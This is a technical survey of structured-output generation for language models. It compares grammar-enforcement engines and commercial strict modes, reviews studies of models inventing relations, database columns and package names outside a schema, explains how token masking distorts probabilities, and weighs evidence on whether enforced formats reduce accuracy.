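| Guidance | 98%, 98% | 90%, 96% | 60%, 69% |
| XGrammar | 100%, 93% | 91%, 87% | 69%, 41% |
| OpenAI | 89%, 100% | 30%, 97% | 9%, 100% |
| Google's Gemini | 86%, 100% | 8%, 88% | under 1% accepted |

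OpenAI rejected 91% of the large schemas, but all its outputs were valid for the schemas it accepted. XGrammar accepted far more but produced valid output for fewer than half. Geng and colleagues conclude that the commercial providers chose to support only the features they could enforce reliably.

The figures for the open-source engines need some caution because they come from a very small model, Llama-3.2-1B, with one output per schema. Timeouts also counted as failures, which explains much of Outlines' low compliance. OpenAI and Google ran their own, much stronger models, so the rows are not directly comparable. The benchmark dates from January 2025, and by that May OpenAI had switched to LLGuidance, a redesign of the Guidance engine, according to Guidance's *llg go brrr*. Guidance came out best, but some of the people who created the benchmark also helped develop LLGuidance.

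A single valid output also doesn't prove that the engine enforced anything, because the model may have followed the schema unaided. To test the engines, Geng and colleagues used the official JSON Schema test suite, which has 45 categories of rules with examples of valid and invalid data. An engine can fail by letting invalid data through (under-constrained) or by blocking valid data (over-constrained). XGrammar failed to compile schemas in 3 categories but let invalid data through in 38. Guidance failed to compile schemas in 25 and let invalid data through in one. For a developer who relies on the guarantee, an error message is much better than a silently ignored rule.

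XGrammar still had this weakness in October 2026. *DConstrain* (2026), which presents a rival compiler, tested XGrammar on 305 schemas that the rival had rejected because they combine sub-schemas in difficult ways. XGrammar accepted 298 of them with its strict setting on. For 124 of those 298, about 42%, a search found at least one complete text that XGrammar would allow but the schema forbids.

One of these schemas uses the keyword "oneOf", which requires a value to match exactly one of several options. The options include "integer" and "number". The value 0 matches both, so the schema forbids it, but XGrammar accepts it. Whoever wrote the schema probably meant "at least one", so this error may do no harm. That reasoning does not excuse another error, in which XGrammar accepts a bare 0 where the schema requires an object with named fields.

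The 42% applies only to schemas chosen for their difficulty, and the search shows what an engine would permit, not how often a model would write it. The rival compiler has the opposite weakness. It rejected almost 19% of the 5,754 benchmark schemas in its main test.

*STAGE* (2026) gives an idea of how XGrammar performs in ordinary use. XGrammar compiled 798 of 851 schemas, and on those it raised a small Qwen model's share of schema-valid output from 92.1% to 95.2%. With a complete and correct grammar, every finished output would have been valid. After the model was trained for the task, adding the grammar lowered its share of valid output by four points. A correct mask can't make a finished valid output invalid, so the likely causes are schemas that didn't compile, faults in the grammar, and outputs that were cut off.

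Commercial strict modes have also lowered validity overall. *ExtractBench* tested six models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on extracting data from 35 long or complicated documents. Of the 210 outputs, 107 were valid when the schema was in the prompt, but only 77 were valid with each provider's strict mode.

Most of this drop came from résumés. All three providers rejected the résumé schema, which had given 26 valid outputs when it was only text in a prompt. Without résumés, the totals are 81 and 77, but individual results changed greatly in both directions. With the schema enforced, the two Claude models produced valid output only for sports results, while GPT-5.2's share of correct fields on research papers rose from 6% to 51%. No model produced valid output for financial reports, which have 369 fields, with or without enforcement. The limits may have changed since the study in February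 2026, but a developer with a large schema should still check that the provider accepts it.

### Fixed lists and free text

Even a perfect engine enforces only what the schema specifies, and most schemas contain fields that accept any text. In OpenAI's launch example, an assistant turns a question about late deliveries into a database query. The schema restricts the columns the query returns to a list of seven names, so the model can't invent an eighth. But the query also filters the orders by some condition, and there the schema accepts any text as the column name. The model could filter on "delivery_date", which isn't among the seven, and the output would still be schema-valid.

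A workaround in Anthropic's documentation has the same effect. Strict mode requires the developer to list every key in advance. When the keys are unknown, the company suggests a list of pairs, each with a text field called "key" and another called "value". The model can then write any key.

When the schema lists the allowed keys or values, correct enforcement prevents a completed output from containing any others. It can't ensure that the model picks the right one, because the software computes the mask from the schema and the text so far, without using the invoice. In tests of *DConstrain* with two diffusion models, which fill in many tokens at once, every output was schema-valid, but only about 82% were correct.

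## Do models produce items that are absent from the schema they were given?

Models do produce items that are absent from the schema if the schema is only text in the prompt. A correct mask over a fixed list makes such items impossible, so the studies that count them either describe the schema without enforcing it or supply no schema. The clearest rates come from two small models from 2023, which used a relation missing from the supplied list in about 7% to 17% of the facts they extracted. Current models probably do this less, since they follow prompted schemas much better, but recent studies seldom count items absent from the schema separately from other mistakes.

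### Two small models and 29 ontologies

Mihindukulasooriya and colleagues built *Text2KGBench* from two collections. One has 10 ontologies of 7 to 15 relations each, based on the public database Wikidata, with 13,474 Wikipedia sentences. The other has 19 ontologies of 18 to 68 relations each, based on DBpedia, a database extracted from Wikipedia, with 4,860 sentences.

They tested Vicuna-13B and Alpaca-LoRA-13B, two 13-billion-parameter versions of Meta's LLaMA. Each prompt contained the ontology's types and relations, a worked example similar to the test sentence, and the test sentence itself. Nothing forced the models to follow the ontology. The table gives the share of extracted facts whose relation was not on the list.

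| Sentences | Vicuna-13B | Alpaca-LoRA-13B |
|---|---|---|
| Wikidata, all | 17% | 13% |
| Wikidata, checked by hand | 16% | 13% |
| Wikidata, newly made up | 14% | 14% |
| DBpedia | 7% | 9% |

The third row covers 174 sentences that the annotators made up, such as one about John Doe starring in "The Fake Movie". The models could not have seen these in training, yet the rate hardly changed.

Vicuna's rate varied much more between subjects, from 6% for the music ontology to 41% for culture. A short list of relations doesn't seem to explain culture's high rate alone. It leaves more of what a sentence states without a matching relation, but the space ontology has 7 relations to culture's 8, and its rate was only 7%.

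These rates depend heavily on how the benchmark compares names. It accepts different forms of a word for people and places, so "American" matches "America", but it requires the exact name for relations. Vicuna extracted directed(The Gallopin Gaucho, Walt Disney) from a sentence about the film's co-directors. This relation is named "director" in the ontology, so the output counts as a relation hallucination even though the fact is right. Mihindukulasooriya and colleagues don't report how many cases were like this, so an unknown part of the 17% is harmless rewording.

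The check is also lenient because it looks only at the relation's name, so an output that swapped the film and its director would still conform. Only 22% to 42% of the extracted facts matched the expected ones, so these models were better at using only the listed relations than at extracting the right facts.

### The same fact under another name

An experiment from the same year suggests that rewording can account for a large share of mismatches. Lo, Tsai and colleagues (2023), in *On Exploring the Reasoning Capability of Large Language Models with Knowledge Graphs*, took 100 facts from DBpedia, removed the relation from each, and asked three OpenAI models to fill it in. They supplied no list of relation names, so the models had to rely on their training to produce DBpedia's wording.

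GPT-4 gave the same relation as DBpedia 48.6% of the time, but its answer was factually correct 90.2% of the time. About 42% of its answers were therefore true but did not match the database. Many of these were synonyms, such as "bornIn" or "birthLocation" for DBpedia's "birthPlace". When the prompt included a paragraph about the two entities, exact matches rose to 74.2% and correct answers fell to 83.5%, so only about 9% of answers were true but did not match.

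A more recent study, *LEC-KG* (Zeng, Piao and colleagues, 2026), found that DeepSeek-V3 occasionally used relations outside the schema even when the prompt listed every allowed relation. The study extracted facts from Chinese reports on the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals. Without a list, the model produced more than 200 relation names, including "locatedIn", "situatedAt" and "withinRegionOf" for the same spatial relationship. The researchers merged these into 89 relations in eight categories, then added the full list and guidance on common paraphrases to the prompt.

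Zeng and colleagues attribute this to "semantic paraphrasing". That is plausible, given how many synonyms the model used before it had a list, but they report no rate and did not measure how close the extra relations were to the permitted ones. Their check also rejects permitted relations that the model puts in the wrong category. The model must choose a category and then a relation within it, so "locatedIn", one of the 89, would fail if the model put it under "Quantitative" instead of "Spatiotemporal".

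They then ask the model to replace each rejected relation with the closest permitted one, or to answer that none fits. The share of "none fits" answers would indicate how often a rejected relation was not a paraphrase of a permitted one, but they don't report that share either.

### Did "ConferenceChair" exist?

Another example comes from ontology matching, the task of finding which items in two ontologies mean the same thing. *OAEI-LLM* (Qiang, Taylor and colleagues, 2024) describes two ontologies about academic conferences. The class "Chair" in one should match "Chairman" in the other, called CMT, but Llama-3-8B matched it to "ConferenceChair". *OAEI-LLM-T* (Qiang, Taylor and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-4o found the right match and GPT-4o-mini found none.

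This may be an in-schema error rather than an invented class with a plausible name. Qiang and colleagues define a match as a pair with one item from each ontology. If their system followed that definition, "ConferenceChair" was already a class in CMT, and the model picked the wrong one. The match may even be correct, because they label it "disputed", meaning that the experts' reference answer could be wrong.

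The later paper also compares ten models on matching human anatomy to mouse anatomy. Most of the wrong matches were related to the right answer, and very few were irrelevant. Two problems weaken this as evidence that models tend to pick similar items when they make mistakes. GPT-4o, one of the ten models, was used to judge which matches were related. The matching system also used a similarity threshold of 0.90 and the top three candidates, so a dissimilar item presumably had little chance of appearing in the results, whatever the model's own tendency.

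### Invented database columns

Text-to-SQL systems turn a question into a query in SQL, the standard language of databases. A database rejects a query that names a nonexistent column, so this kind of out-of-schema item is easy to detect. Even so, published figures often combine these errors with others.

In *Tracing Recurrent and Emergent Hallucination Patterns in Decomposed Text-to-SQL Generation*, Moore, Verma and Dutt (2026) tested five models from OpenAI and Anthropic, including GPT-4.1-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with the schema in the prompt. They broke 500 benchmark questions into 1,384 questions of increasing difficulty and used software to sort the errors in each query into six categories. "Schema contradiction" was one of the two most common. It covers unknown tables and columns, but also real columns whose table is missing from the query, and quotation marks from another SQL dialect.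 The number of errors in this category therefore doesn't show how often the models invented a column.

Models that contradicted the schema on an easier version of a question were also relatively likely to do so in the final query. For most models and most kinds of error, recurrence was more likely when the model could see its earlier queries. The models may have been copying wrong names from their own text, but Moore and colleagues stress that their experiment can't identify the cause.

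In *Schema-Aware Localisation (SAL)*, Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026) asked GPT-4o-mini 500 questions about an Oracle sales database. With no schema in the prompt, 488 of the 500 queries it wrote failed, mainly because they named columns that did not exist. Adding a short, manually written description of the schema raised the share of correct answers from about 2% to 62%.

Only 2.6% of queries failed with their full system, which combines a prompt that lists the columns with software that checks each name, corrects some of them, and has the model retry up to twice. That figure therefore doesn't measure how often a model invents columns when the schema is merely in the prompt.

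A low error rate per column name can still make many queries fail. Suppose each column name a model writes has an independent 1% chance of being absent from the schema. A query with 20 column references then has about an 18% chance (1 − 0.99^20) of containing at least one nonexistent column, which causes the database to reject the whole query.

For newer models, the problem seems to have shifted to misuse of real columns. In *Semantic Layers for Reliable LLM-Powered Data Analytics*, Rumiantsau and Fokeev (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 the full schema of a retail database with 25 tables. The models answered 46% to 51% of the questions correctly. Errors included using the wrong sales table, searching for "recent" sales in data that ends in 2009, and adding up daily stock counts as if each were a new delivery, which gave totals about a thousand times too high.

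None of those mistakes involves an invented column. However, Rumiantsau and Fokeev list the mistakes that were corrected by a document explaining the data, which might not correct an invented name. They also work for Cube, which sells software for supplying such explanations. Their study suggests that invented columns are no longer the main problem for strong models, but it doesn't report how often they occur.

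The figures for tool calls also don't measure how often models called a tool that did not exist. In the *XGrammar-2* tests described earlier, Llama models without enforcement failed to produce a schema-valid call 33% to 78% of the time, but that counts every kind of violation.

### Package names, where the list is too long to supply

The best recent measurements concern software packages, which are bundles of code that programmers download by name from a public registry. Python's registry, PyPI, has about 857,000 names, and JavaScript's, npm, has about 4.2 million. Nobody puts a full registry in a prompt, so a model has to recall which packages exist. Invented packages show what kinds of names models make up, although they aren't strictly out-of-schema items because the model was never given the list.

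It is also a security risk. An attacker can register a name that models tend to invent and wait for someone to install it.

In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) gave about 40,000 programming questions to each of five models and checked every package name against the live registries.

| | Invented, share of package mentions | Responses with an invented package |
|---|---|---|
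| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.6% | 2.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.1% | 2.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.8% | 3.4% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.8% | 2.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.0% | 2.2% |

GPT-5.4-mini has the highest rate in one column and the lowest in the other, mostly because it gave no usable code for 31.5% of the questions.

In an earlier study that put the same questions to models from 2023 and 2024, the rate averaged 5.2% of mentions for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones. DeepSeek V3.2, an open model, is now level with the commercial ones. The best commercial models have barely improved, since GPT-4 Turbo's rate was already 3.6% in the earlier study.

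As with "directed" and "director", the result depends on what counts as the same name. Churilov originally reported rates of 4.6% to 6.1% and later lowered all of them by about a fifth. Python programs often load a package under a different name from the one in the registry (PyYAML is loaded as "yaml", for instance). The original count had treated many of these correct names as inventions, and fixing this was the largest correction.

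A hallucinated name can also match something that exists. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) tested small coding models that run on a user's computer, partly with prompts designed to mislead them. Half of the package names they hallucinated were already on PyPI, as low-quality packages registered under likely names or as lookalikes of real ones. Checking only whether a name exists would not catch any of these.

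The list of registered packages also changes. Of the 2,282 names that Churilov's five models invented, 25 were registered within about six months. At least 23 other names that the models suggested had once belonged to malicious packages that the registries later removed. In those cases, the model may have reproduced a real package's name rather than invented one.

### Four reasons for a name that isn't on the list

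Several different things can go wrong here, although they are often all explained as models inferring items similar to the ones they were given. The table gives an example of each.

| | The schema has | The model writes | Does it keep the meaning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renaming | `director` | `directed` | Yes |
| Sibling | `Chairman` | `ConferenceChair` | Not exactly |
| Learned convention | `O_ORDERDATE` | `ORDERDATE` | Yes |
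| Missing concept | card, cash, cheque | bank transfer | Yes |

Zeng and colleagues describe renaming, in which the model has the right concept but gives it a different name from the one listed. This is unsurprising, since a list in the prompt doesn't stop the model from using other common names for the same thing. Two names may also begin with the same token, so a model can copy the start of a listed name and then finish it differently.

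A sibling is a different concept from the same family, so using it may make the statement false. The documented examples are mostly items that exist in the schema, as "ConferenceChair" appears to be. Lo and colleagues found that models often chose a more popular relation over the right one, such as "owner" where the text described a founder, or "starring" where it described a producer. All of these relations exist in DBpedia. A model could also pick a sibling that the schema lacks, such as "debit card" on an invoice form that offers only "card", "cash" and "cheque".

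The name in the third row follows a naming convention from the training data. Every column in the Oracle database starts with an abbreviation of its table's name, so the order date is `O_ORDERDATE`. Models tend to write `ORDERDATE`, the form most databases would use. Mishra and colleagues found this error predictable enough for their software to restore the missing prefix without querying the model again.

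Invented package names are independent evidence of such habits. All five models Churilov tested invented the same 104 names. One is `@ember/service`, a real module of the Ember framework that can't be installed as a separate package. JavaScript packages often have names of that form, and the models seem to have extended the pattern. Churilov suggests that other shared names come from tutorials that refer to a package by an informal name, and different companies train on many of the same tutorials.

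These habits don't explain all the invented names. The 104 shared names are less than 5% of the total, and a pair of models had, on average, only about a fifth of their combined invented names in common.

The last row is the invoice example from earlier, where the model's answer is true and the schema is incomplete. Lo and colleagues saw this with facts as well as names. All three of their models stated that the director Tim Burton attended the California Institute of the Arts, which is correct but was missing from DBpedia. A study that counts every departure from the list as a hallucination will count correct answers like this one too.

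Enforcement affects these cases differently. If a mask blocks "directed", the model will probably write "director", and the output improves. If the mask blocks "bank transfer", every remaining answer is false. A developer therefore can't tell from a single out-of-schema rate whether enforcement would help.

### Are invented items closer to the list than chance?

Most of these studies assert that invented items resemble real ones, or give a few examples, but don't measure the resemblance. Churilov measured it by edit distance, the number of single-character insertions, deletions or replacements needed to turn one name into another. Of the 104 names that all five models invented, 54 were one edit away from a registered package's name.

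That is weaker evidence of near misses than it sounds, because with so many registered names, even a made-up name is often close to a real one. Churilov notes that the count rises to 81 of the 104 within two edits, but considers this figure uninformative for the same reason. Package names use 26 letters, 10 digits and the hyphen, so an eight-character name has 621 strings one edit away and more than 100,000 within two.

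Churilov gives no baseline for how many comparable made-up names would fall within one edit of a real name, so it's unclear whether 54 out of 104 is a lot. There is weak evidence that chance isn't the only cause. Npm has about five times as many names as PyPI, so chance alone should put a larger share of the invented npm names within one edit of a real one, but only 5 of 16 were that close, compared with 49 of 88 for PyPI. However, 16 names are too few to support a conclusion, and four of them carry an organization's prefix, which Churilov counted separately.

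Pelgrom and Grahn (2025), in *Different Hallucinations calls for Different Solutions*, also measured similarity, but for values instead of listed items. They had GPT-4o and an open model, ARIA, read 3,000 Swedish receipts with the schema in the prompt, then compared the wrong values in five fields with the correct ones. GPT-4o got 644 of 15,000 values wrong. Of these errors, 403 were slips in presenting the correct value, such as reading an 8 as a 3, and all of these were more than 60% similar to the correct value. Another 103 were words or numbers that were not misreadings of the receipt, and Pelgrom and Grahn attribute them to the model's training data.

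They acknowledge that the slips resemble the right values partly by definition, since they classed a mistake as a slip when it was close to the right value. Most fields also accepted any text or number, so a wrong merchant name, for example, still fit the schema.

A good test would compare the names a model invents when it is given the schema with the names the same model produces for the same questions without it. The second set is influenced by the topic and the model's tendencies, but not by the schema. Random strings would be a poor comparison, because almost any sensible English name is closer to a schema than "xqzvtk" is.

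The researcher would first remove every name that is actually in the schema from both sets, since out-of-schema items are by definition not exact matches. For each remaining name x, the next step is to find the most similar item s in the schema S:

m(x) = max_{s∈S} sim(x, s)

Here sim is a similarity score. The result of the test is the difference

T = (average m with the schema shown) − (average m without it)

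To test whether T could be due to chance, the researcher randomly swaps the labels "shown" and "not shown" within each question and recalculates T, thousands of times. If fewer than 5% of the recalculated values are at least as large as the original, chance is an unlikely explanation.

Suppose that 60% of the names a model invents when it can see the schema are within one edit of a listed item, and 55% of those it invents when it can't. Most of the resemblance would then occur even without the schema, because people who design databases and people who write about them use similar words. Someone who reported only the 60% would mistakenly attribute that resemblance to the model imitating the schema.

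The test should measure similarity with both a spelling score and a meaning score, and report them separately. Edit distance alone would miss the match between "bornIn" and "birthPlace", which mean the same thing but are spelled differently. It would also make some serious errors look trivial. In the codes that US hospitals use for diagnoses, E10.9 is type 1 diabetes without complications and E11.9 is type 2. There are tens of thousands of these codes, many one character apart, so an invented code is likely to be spelled much like a real one however the model produced it.

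A variation could separate imitation of the schema from habits learned in training. The researcher renames the schema's columns, for example from "order_date" to "purchase_day", and asks the model the same questions. If the model still writes "order_date", the name comes from its training. If it writes "purchase_date", it has probably adapted the name in the schema, as the similar-item explanation predicts. With a strong current model, the test may need tens of thousands of queries to collect enough invented names.

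## Why can output that satisfies a schema still be false?

The mask doesn't use the invoice, so it can't distinguish a true value from a false one if the schema allows both. It sometimes makes a false value more probable.

### When the list lacks the true value

For the invoice marked "paid by bank transfer", suppose the model gives "bank transfer" a probability of 0.92, "card" 0.05, "cash" 0.02 and "cheque" 0.01. Once the software blocks "bank transfer", the probability of "card" rises to 0.625. The model would have been right 92% of the time without the schema, but every answer the schema allows is wrong.

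The new probabilities are also misleading as a measure of confidence. A developer who sees 0.625 beside "card" might conclude that the customer probably paid by card, although the model originally gave that answer a probability of 0.05. The amount of probability the software blocked, here 92%, is a better warning sign, but the finished output doesn't show it.

Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, prove that blocking tokens never makes the correct answer less probable, provided that the schema allows that answer. Let P be the model's original probability of writing the correct answer. At each token of that answer, some share of the probability stays unblocked, and Z is the product of those shares. With blocking, the probability of the correct answer becomes

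P / Z

Z is at most 1, so the result is at least P. Nguyen and colleagues say schemas usually meet their condition because developers let the answer field take any value. A schema that restricts the answer to a fixed list of payment methods fails the condition for this invoice.

### A required field and a silent source

Even a complete list of allowed values can lead to hallucination if the source doesn't contain the information. If an invoice doesn't mention how the customer paid, it supports none of the listed methods, so "card" is a hallucination in this report's sense even if the customer did pay by card.

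OpenAI's strict mode, for example, has no optional fields. One schema in the company's documentation, for a weather reading, requires a temperature between −130 and 130. If a model has to fill in that schema from a message that says only that it is sunny in Lisbon, it must write a temperature that the message doesn't include.

When the source doesn't give a value, the model can write "not stated" in a text field or leave it empty. It can't do this in a field that requires a number or an option from a fixed list, unless the schema allows null. OpenAI's launch example for meeting notes allows null for a task's due date, but an invented date also satisfies the schema, so the model still has to choose null when the notes give no deadline.

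### Any date will do

For free text and numbers, a schema can check the type and sometimes other constraints. OpenAI's strict mode supports number ranges, text patterns and a few standard formats, such as dates and email addresses. A field in date format can't contain "next Friday", but it accepts any valid date, including the wrong one. An invoice total with a minimum of zero can still be 1,200 when the total on the invoice is 120.

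*The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula et al., 2026) gives examples from real outputs. Participants in a meeting about a new product described the target market as aged 15 to 35, but a model wrote "25 to 35". Another model called someone an "American country music artist" where the source supported only "country music artist". "American" may well be true, so the second error is a failure of faithfulness but perhaps not of factuality.

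Singh and colleagues argue that such errors are harder to catch in JSON than in prose because the correct format makes them look authoritative. That is plausible, but they give examples and don't measure how often readers miss the errors.

### Right values in the wrong places

A model can also copy every value correctly but put some of them in the wrong fields. One question in the same benchmark is whether the film directors Hal Ashby and Ciro Ippolito had the same nationality. According to the source, Ashby was American and Ippolito is Italian. The schema has fields for each director's name and nationality, and for a true-or-false answer.

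Suppose a model swaps the two nationalities. The output then contains two false statements, but it is schema-valid, every name and nationality in it appears in the source, and the final answer, "false", is still correct. A program that stores the directors' details will save both false statements.

The same mistake is easy to make with invoices, which often have two dates, two addresses, and totals with and without tax. JSON Schema has no keyword for comparing two fields, so a schema can't require the due date to be later than the issue date.

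### How blocking one token at a time distorts the output

Suppose a model writes two digits, and the schema allows only 00 and 11. The first digit is 0 with probability 0.9 and 1 with probability 0.1. After a 0, the model writes another 0 with probability 0.01. After a 1, it writes another 1 with probability 0.9.

| Output | Model's own probability | With token-by-token blocking | Model's probability, given that the output is valid |
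|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0.9% | 90% | 9.1% |
| 11 | 9% | 10% | 90.9% |
| 01 | 89.1% | 0% | 0% |
| 10 | 1% | 0% | 0% |

Both digits can begin a valid output, so the software blocks nothing at the first step, and the model writes 0 in 90% of samples. After a 0, the software allows only another 0. The last column shows the results of letting the model generate freely and keeping only the valid outputs. The model assigns 11 ten times the probability of 00, but blocking makes it write 00 nine times as often as 11.

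Something similar could happen on an invoice form whose status field allows only "paid" and "unpaid", although here the list contains the true value, unlike in the bank transfer example. A model that would otherwise answer "unclear" may write "un" first. The software then blocks "clear", so the model has to finish the word as "unpaid", even if it gave "paid" a much higher probability than "unpaid".

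This doesn't contradict the proof by Nguyen and colleagues. If 11 is the correct answer, blocking raises its probability from 9% to 10%, so the model does no worse than without a schema. But keeping only valid outputs would raise it to 91%.

### Grammar-aligned decoding and its cost

Park, Wang and colleagues (2024) demonstrated the distortion on a real model, Mixtral-8x7B, in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*. They asked it for a string of 0s and 1s that ends in 1, and without constraints it complied about 90% of the time. Then they enforced a grammar that allows only 00000 and five-digit strings starting with 1, and only 30% of the outputs ended in 1. The model chose 0 as its first digit about half the time, and after that it could only write 00000.

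The simplest way to avoid the distortion is rejection sampling, which means generating outputs without constraints and discarding the invalid ones. In the two-digit example, this discards nine out of ten outputs. With a long output and a strict schema, almost every attempt may be invalid.

Park and colleagues instead correct the probability of each token. Let u be the text so far, v a possible next token, and p(v | u) the model's probability for v. Let c(uv) be the probability that the model would end up with a valid output if it continued freely after v. The correct probability q is then

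q(v | u) = p(v | u) · c(uv) / Σ_w p(w | u) · c(uw)

where the sum runs over all possible next tokens w. In the two-digit example, c is 0.01 after a 0 and 0.9 after a 1. The weights of the two digits are therefore 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 and 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, which gives the 9% and 91% in the table. Ordinary blocking amounts to treating c as 1 whenever a valid ending exists, however improbable it is.

Nobody can compute c exactly for realistic outputs, because that would mean adding up the probabilities of all valid endings. Park and colleagues propose a method called ASAp, which estimates c from repeated samples. It starts with ordinary blocking and records how much probability it blocks. In the example, the first sample is probably 00. That sample shows that 99% of the probability after a 0 goes to invalid continuations, so the chance of 00 in the next sample drops from 90% to about 8%. Once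 the model has also written 11, the estimates are exact and the chance of 00 settles at 9%.

ASAp takes far longer to converge on real grammars. Park and colleagues drew 2,000 samples for each of 36 tasks, mostly writing short programs, and on some tasks the distribution barely improved. The effect on correctness was mixed. On one task, ASAp produced a correct program in 1,588 of the 2,000 samples, compared with 12 for ordinary blocking. On another, where ASAp converged slowly, it produced 69 correct programs, compared with 363 for ordinary blocking. A firm that wants one answer per invoice is unlikely to be able to afford thousands of samples for each.

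Later methods try to reduce this drawback. *AdapTrack* (2025) goes back and revises earlier tokens, depending on how much probability the constraint has ruled out, and *The Parser Already Knows* (2026) proposes a lightweight correction during generation. *GrammarRL* (2026) instead addresses the problem in training, by rewarding the model for good outputs under the grammar. Across three tasks and three model sizes, this raised scores by an average of 9.8 points over ordinary constrained decoding, with no extra computation per output.

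*Future Validity is the Missing Statistic* (2026) proves that the distortion also affects a broad class of systems that use speculative decoding. In this common method for speeding up generation, a small model drafts tokens and a larger one checks them.

All these corrections are meant to preserve the model's relative probabilities for the outputs that the schema allows, so they can't help with the bank transfer. If each payment method is a single token, grammar-aligned decoding still gives "card" a probability of 0.625.

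### Does a required format make models less accurate?

Some researchers suspect that requiring a format such as JSON makes a model worse at the task itself. In *Let Me Speak Freely?*, Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024) reported that format restrictions reduced models' ability to reason, and that stricter restrictions generally reduced it more.

In some of their tests, accuracy fell sharply when the prompt specified JSON with particular fields. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, GPT-3.5 Turbo fell from 76% in plain text to 49% in JSON, and Claude 3 Haiku fell from 87% to 23%, while Gemini 1.5 Flash stayed at 89%. But about 60% of Claude's JSON answers to these problems couldn't be read as JSON, so much of its drop was probably a formatting failure, which enforcing the format would prevent.

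The order of the fields caused another large drop. In the Last Letter task, the model joins the last letters of several names. In JSON mode, GPT-3.5 Turbo always wrote its answer before its reasoning, so the reasoning could not inform the answer. OpenAI's strict mode now writes fields in the order the schema gives, so a developer can put the reasoning first.

Tam and colleagues also found that JSON mode sometimes improved classification. Gemini 1.5 Flash, for example, became much better at choosing among 49 diagnoses. When they tested OpenAI's strict mode on GPT-4o-mini, most of the loss on reasoning tasks disappeared:

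| | Plain text | JSON mode | Enforced schema |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 94.6% | 87.0% | 91.7% |
| Shuffled Objects | 82.9% | 76.4% | 81.8% |
| Last Letter | 83.1% | 76.0% | 86.1% |

The Shuffled Objects task is to work out who holds what after a series of swaps. The differences between plain text and the enforced schema are no larger than those between differently worded prompts.

In *Say What You Mean*, a reply from the makers of Outlines, Kurt pointed out that one of the JSON prompts for Last Letter mentioned neither JSON nor the fields the model should fill in. The scores also depended on how software extracted the final answer. One set of recorded plain-text answers scored 35%, 57% or 61% when only the extraction method changed.

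Kurt reran the three tasks on Llama-3-8B with better prompts. Enforcing a structure raised accuracy from 77% to 78% on GSM8K, from 73% to 77% on Last Letter and from 41% to 44% on Shuffled Objects. These gains are small. Last Letter has 150 test questions, so four points is about six answers. Kurt's company also has a commercial interest in the result. An independent replication, *Structured outputs can hurt the performance of LLMs* (dylancastillo.co, 2024), also found major flaws in the original study but still concluded that structured output can reduce performance.

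*The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) separated the effect of asking for a format from the effect of enforcing it. It tested six open-weight models on competition mathematics, graduate-level science questions and logic puzzles. Average accuracy fell from 61.5% with free-form answers to 57.3% when the prompt asked for a format, and to 55.7% when software also enforced it, so most of the loss came from asking for the format.

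However, the average covers four formats, and enforcement did more harm in some combinations of task and format. For mathematics in JSON, the published results imply that enforcement increased the average loss from about 7 points to about 11. SmolLM3-3B, the smallest model, lost 23 points.

Three newer commercial models showed little or no loss when the prompt only asked for a format. With JSON enforced, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast scored slightly higher than in free-form text on all three tasks. GPT-5.4-nano also performed well with JSON, but its accuracy in mathematics fell by 59 points when Lee and colleagues enforced XML. It filled the answer field with placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints." The older GPT-5-nano performed well with the same XML, so the problem seems specific to GPT-5.4-nano.

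Nguyen and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion in October 2026. They compared the output of ten open models with and without enforcement, using the same prompt and format, and found that enforcement matched or improved accuracy. Most of the gain, up to 17.4 points, came from rules that carry information about the answer, such as a requirement that it have exactly four letters, rather than from rules about format alone.

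Much of the disagreement between the two studies probably comes from how they score invalid output. Lee and colleagues search it for the answer and give credit if the answer is right, which is better for judging whether a format interferes with reasoning. Nguyen and colleagues count it as wrong, which suits a firm whose accounting software can only read valid JSON.

Nguyen and colleagues also treat the model's reasoning as fixed in their proof. If the model reasons inside the JSON, blocking can change that reasoning, and they accept that the effect could then be in either direction.

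Both studies support letting the model reason freely before it has to follow a format. When Lee and colleagues had models answer in ordinary text and then convert the answer in a second step, accuracy improved significantly in 42 of 72 comparisons and worsened in 2. The second step roughly doubles the number of tokens. *Thinking Before Constraining* (2026), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, describes a method that does both in one pass by enforcing the format only for the final answer, which adds 5 to 20 tokens.

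The evidence of harm from schemas is strongest for small models on hard problems. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) argues that a schema can take up a substantial part of the capacity of a model with fewer than 3 billion parameters. In *From Hallucination to Structure Snowballing* (2026), a model correcting its own answers got 38% right in a fixed structure and 50% in free text, though the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.059). Lee and colleagues expect smaller effects on simple extraction. Reading a payment method off an invoice is a task of this kind, since it takes little reasoning.

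### How often is valid output wrong?

Singh and colleagues measured validity and accuracy separately for 21 models. Each model received a text, a question and a schema, and had to return JSON. The texts were Wikipedia passages, scanned documents already converted to text, and meeting transcripts. Each cell gives the share of outputs that were schema-valid, followed by the share of values that exactly matched the reference answer.

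| | Wikipedia | Scanned documents | Meetings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.9%, 82.5% | 92.0%, 54.6% | 86.9%, 18.0% |
| GLM-4.7 | 97.2%, 83.0% | 84.9%, 57.5% | 90.4%, 21.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 98.3%, 82.2% | 78.6%, 55.9% | 86.0%, 23.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.4%, 80.9% | 88.7%, 46.6% | 95.6%, 20.1% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 94.5%, 79.8% | 99.5%, 67.2% | 77.3%, 17.8% |

On the Wikipedia passages, almost all of GPT-5.4's outputs were valid, but only 48.6% were correct in every field.

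These figures overstate how many values were false. The scoring counts "USA" as wrong if the reference answer is "United States", and a list in a different order loses points even if every item is right. Some schemas also have a free-text "reasoning" field, where an exact match is unlikely. With partial credit for overlapping words, GPT-5.4's score on the Wikipedia passages rises from 82.5% to 88.7%. Singh and colleagues estimate that about 3% of the reference records for these passages contained errors. They also switched off the models' reasoning where they could.

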